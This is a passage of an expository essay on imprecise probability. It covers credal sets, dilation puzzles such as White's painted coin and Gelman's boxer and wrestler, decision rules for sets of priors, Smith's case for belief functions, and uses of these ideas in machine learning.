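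The model also makes a definite forecast. With s = 2, the probability that the first two tosses land the same way is at least 2/3. With s = 1, it is at least 3/4. For birthdays, with s = 2, the probability that the first two people we meet share one is at least 1/3. Someone who is ignorant about each category separately can therefore still hold a strong opinion about whether the observations will resemble each other, and this opinion lets the model learn quickly.

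A large sample does not always produce a narrow range. In an example of Bernard's, an event has not occurred in 100 trials, and we ask whether its chance is above 1 in 1,000. With s = 1, the probability that the chance is above 1 in 1,000 ranges from 0 to 0.905. This wide range is a useful warning, because 100 trials without an occurrence are quite likely whether the chance is slightly above or slightly below 1 in 1,000.

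In *Limits of Learning from Imperfect Observations under Prior Ignorance*, Piatti, Zaffalon and Trojani (2005) reached a more worrying result by supposing that an observer sometimes records the wrong category. If the observer could mistake any category for any other, the range of probabilities for the next true outcome stays at 0 to 1, however much data we collect and however rare the mistakes are. After two recorded heads, with s = 2, the range for heads is 0.5 to 1 if mistakes are impossible, but 0 to 1 if they happen once in a billion tosses.

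This happens because the set includes priors that give a probability of almost 1 to the coin always landing tails. A single head would rule that out if the record were certain to be correct, but if the record might be wrong, every recorded head could be a mistake. In an example with 35 observations and a 20% error rate, Piatti and colleagues found that the upper probability of one outcome seemed to be about 0.34, but rose to 1 when they included priors that gave that outcome a probability above 0.99999. Leaving those priors out would solve the practical problem, but again someone has to decide which priors are too extreme to include.

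### When learning makes a probability vaguer

Suppose you have no idea whether some claim is true, but a friend knows. The friend paints over the faces of a fair coin so that you can't tell which side is heads, then writes the claim on one side and its negation on the other, putting whichever is true on the heads side. The coin is tossed and lands with the claim showing. How probable is it that the coin landed heads?

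This puzzle comes from the philosopher Roger White. Take a prior that gives the claim a probability of x:

1. The claim shows if it is true and the coin landed heads, which has probability x/2, or if it is false and the coin landed tails, which has probability (1 − x)/2. The total is 1/2.
2. The probability of heads, given that the claim shows, is x/2 divided by 1/2, which is x.

Before the toss, every prior gave heads a probability of 1/2. Afterwards, the probability of heads is x, which can be anything from 0 to 1. If the negation had shown instead, the probability of heads would have been 1 − x, with the same range. This widening is called *dilation*. White thinks it is plainly wrong, because you have learned nothing that bears on how a fair coin landed.

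Joyce replied that you have learned something relevant, because if you were sure of the claim, seeing it would tell you that the coin landed heads. Smith objects that this explains how the model produces dilation but not why dilation is correct. In a 2015 article (abstract on PhilArchive), Casey Hart and Michael Titelbaum give White a different answer. They argue that you have learned that the coin landed heads if and only if the claim is true, and that learning a statement of that form has surprising effects on precise probabilities too. Someone who gave the claim 0.9 would now give heads 0.9, even though they knew the coin was fair.

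That comparison makes dilation much less strange. Heads and the claim must now have the same probability, so if you have no definite opinion about the claim, you can't have one about heads. It is still odd that you could predict this vagueness in advance. Bas van Fraassen's *Reflection Principle* requires your present opinion to match the opinion you expect to have later. In *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle*, Topey argues that combining this principle with Joyce's account can lead to inconsistent beliefs, so a defender of credal sets must either reject the principle or accept a precise probability in White's case.

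A defender might point out that each individual prior in the set satisfies the principle. For example, a prior of 0.9 for the claim gives heads a probability of 0.9 if the claim shows and 0.1 if it doesn't, and these two probabilities average to 1/2. The two outcomes look identical only when we reduce the set to its lowest and highest values.

### The boxer and the wrestler

Andrew Gelman published a similar example in 2006. The world's greatest boxer fights the world's greatest wrestler, and somebody tosses a fair coin. We know nothing about who would win. A person who saw both events then tells us that either the coin landed heads and the boxer won, or it landed tails and the wrestler won. The methods give these probabilities:

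| Method | Heads, before | Heads, after | Boxer wins, before | Boxer wins, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prior, uniform on the winner | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Set of all priors for the winner | 1/2 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Belief function, vacuous on the winner | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 to 1 | 1/2 |

Gelman was unhappy with all three approaches. The single prior treats the fight as if it were a coin toss. The set of priors extends our ignorance about the fight to the coin. The belief function turns complete ignorance about the fight into a precise probability of 1/2.

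The set of priors seems to give the right answer about the fight, at least. The coin has a 1/2 chance of matching the result whoever wins, so a report that they match gives no evidence about the boxer. Once we accept that, the range for heads follows.

### Decision rules

A credal set does not by itself determine a choice when its priors disagree. Suppose someone whose set contains every prior can take £1 if there is life around Sirius, £1 if there is no life, or 45p for certain. These are the main rules:

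| Rule | How it chooses | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Highest value under the least favourable prior | 45p |
| Maximax | Highest value under the most favourable prior | Either promise |
| Hurwicz | Highest weighted average of those two values (here, equal weights) | Either promise |
| E-admissibility | Any option that is best under at least one prior | Either promise |
| Maximality | Any option, unless one alternative is better under every prior | All three |

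The philosopher Isaac Levi's E-admissibility rules out the 45p because, under every prior, at least one of the promises is worth 50p or more. Maximality allows the 45p because each promise is worth no more than 45p under at least one prior.

Each rule has a drawback. Maximin can make a person pay to avoid information. In White's example, suppose you can pay 40p for a promise of £1 if the coin landed heads. Before you look at the coin, the promise has an expected value of 50p under every prior, so buying it has an expected gain of 10p. After you look, its lowest expected value across the priors is 0, so you refuse it whichever statement you saw. You would therefore pay up to 10p not to look.

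The Hurwicz rule can value a bet differently depending on whether we value it all at once or in stages, a problem that Giang calls dynamic inconsistency. With equal weights, a promise of £1 if there is life is worth 50p. Now suppose a survey will first look for planets. The promise will be worth nothing if the survey finds none, and 50p if it finds some, because we will still know nothing about life. Averaging these values gives only 25p for the same promise. Maximin and maximax avoid this inconsistency when the set contains every prior, but many people find them too extreme.

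E-admissibility and maximality often leave several options open, and someone who makes only permitted choices can miss a certain gain. Suppose someone is offered, for 45p, a bet that pays £1 if there is life, and later, also for 45p, a bet that pays £1 if there is no life. They may refuse both, since each refusal is best under some prior in their set. But buying both would have gained them 10p for certain, and a person with any single prior would have bought at least one.

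When the set contains every prior, the value of a bet under maximin, maximax and Hurwicz depends only on its best and worst outcomes, however many hypotheses lead to each. Filomeno, in *Suspension of judgment, non-additivity, and additivity of possibilities*, objects to ignoring the number of hypotheses. In the paper's example, Indiana Jones knows that one of ten chests holds treasure, and that one path leads to two of the chests and the other to eight. Filomeno argues that Jones should be more confident that the treasure is on the second path, even though he has no grounds for giving each chest a probability of 1/10. The argument applies only when we know what the possibilities are, so it is more convincing for chests, which can be counted, than for the ways in which a star could be lifeless.

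### Would belief functions be better?

Smith accepts that a single prior can't represent a lack of evidence, but argues for belief functions instead of credal sets. One reason is simplicity, since the vacuous belief function takes only one number to state, while the set of all priors is infinite. He also thinks that supporters of credal sets have assumed, without a good argument, that probability distributions must remain part of the theory.

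Another reason is that evidence can support a proposition without supporting its negation. A detective hears a woman's voice on a recording that has a 10% chance of coming from the crime scene. Her belief that a woman committed the crime rises from 0 to 0.1, while her belief that a man did it stays at 0. If she had instead learned that the criminals tossed a coin to choose who would do it, with a 10% chance of a woman and a 90% chance of a man, her belief that a man did it would have risen to 0.9. Smith says that credal sets can't represent her response to the recording, because raising the lowest probability of "woman" always reduces the highest probability of "man".

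But the plausibility of "man" also falls from 1 to 0.9 in the belief function, and the lowest probability of "man" can stay at 0 in a credal set. As Smith acknowledges, every belief function corresponds to a set of priors with the same lower values. He replies that supporters of credal sets don't want to reduce a set to those values. That is true of many of them, but the disagreement is then about what to call a degree of belief.

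The theories differ more seriously in how they update beliefs on new evidence, and Smith thinks the belief-function approach is clearly better here. He uses another of White's examples. A test tube contains chemical X or chemical Y, and we have no idea which. We run a test that is 90% accurate for either chemical, and the result is X. White thinks we should obviously be 90% confident in X. With the set of all priors, the probability of X still ranges from 0 to 1, while Smith's belief function gives X a belief of 0.9 and leaves 0.1 uncommitted.

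The 90% is not obvious, because a Bayesian gets it only by starting from a prior of 1/2. If the laboratory uses Y ninety-nine times as often as X, a report of X is correct only about 8% of the time. It is also unclear why the other 0.1 should remain uncommitted. If the report of X is wrong, the tube must contain Y, just as the criminals must have chosen a man if their coin did not land on "woman". By Smith's own reasoning about that coin, the 0.1 belongs to Y, which gives exactly the posterior from a uniform prior.

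The same thing happens with White's painted coin. Smith's belief function keeps heads at 1/2 but moves the claim from complete ignorance to 1/2. He defends this by treating the coin as a witness with a 50% chance of telling the truth. He points out that if the friend had used a hundred-sided die with the true statement on only one side, seeing the claim would be strong evidence against it. The die would be ninety-nine times as likely to show the claim if it were false as if it were true. But the coin is equally likely to show the claim either way, so seeing it is no evidence. Someone who had given the claim 0.9 should not move towards 1/2.

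In both examples, belief functions avoid the difficulty by reaching a number that a uniform prior would have given. Credal sets show that the number depends on the prior, but we can't conclude anything about the tube from the set of all priors. A chemist would do better to find out roughly how often the laboratory uses each chemical, which could justify a narrower set.

### Recent applications

Bernard lists uses of the imprecise Dirichlet model in analysing equipment failures, classifying objects and handling missing data. More recently, some machine-learning researchers have adopted credal sets because they doubt that a single prior can express ignorance. Manchingal, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models*, illustrate the point with a deck of cards. The probability of drawing the ace of spades from a complete standard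 deck is 1/52, but an unknown deck might have missing or duplicate cards. They also mistakenly criticise Jeffreys priors for depending on the parametrisation, which Jeffreys designed his rule to avoid.

Caprio and colleagues apply the idea to neural networks. The user chooses a finite number of priors and likelihoods, and the method trains a network for each pair. The credal set contains these priors and all their weighted averages, so a few training runs represent infinitely many priors. In tests on predicting the movement of vehicles and controlling an artificial pancreas, the method did better than an ordinary collection of Bayesian neural networks. The method can learn because its set is far smaller than the set of all priors, but its ranges cover only the disagreements that the user included.
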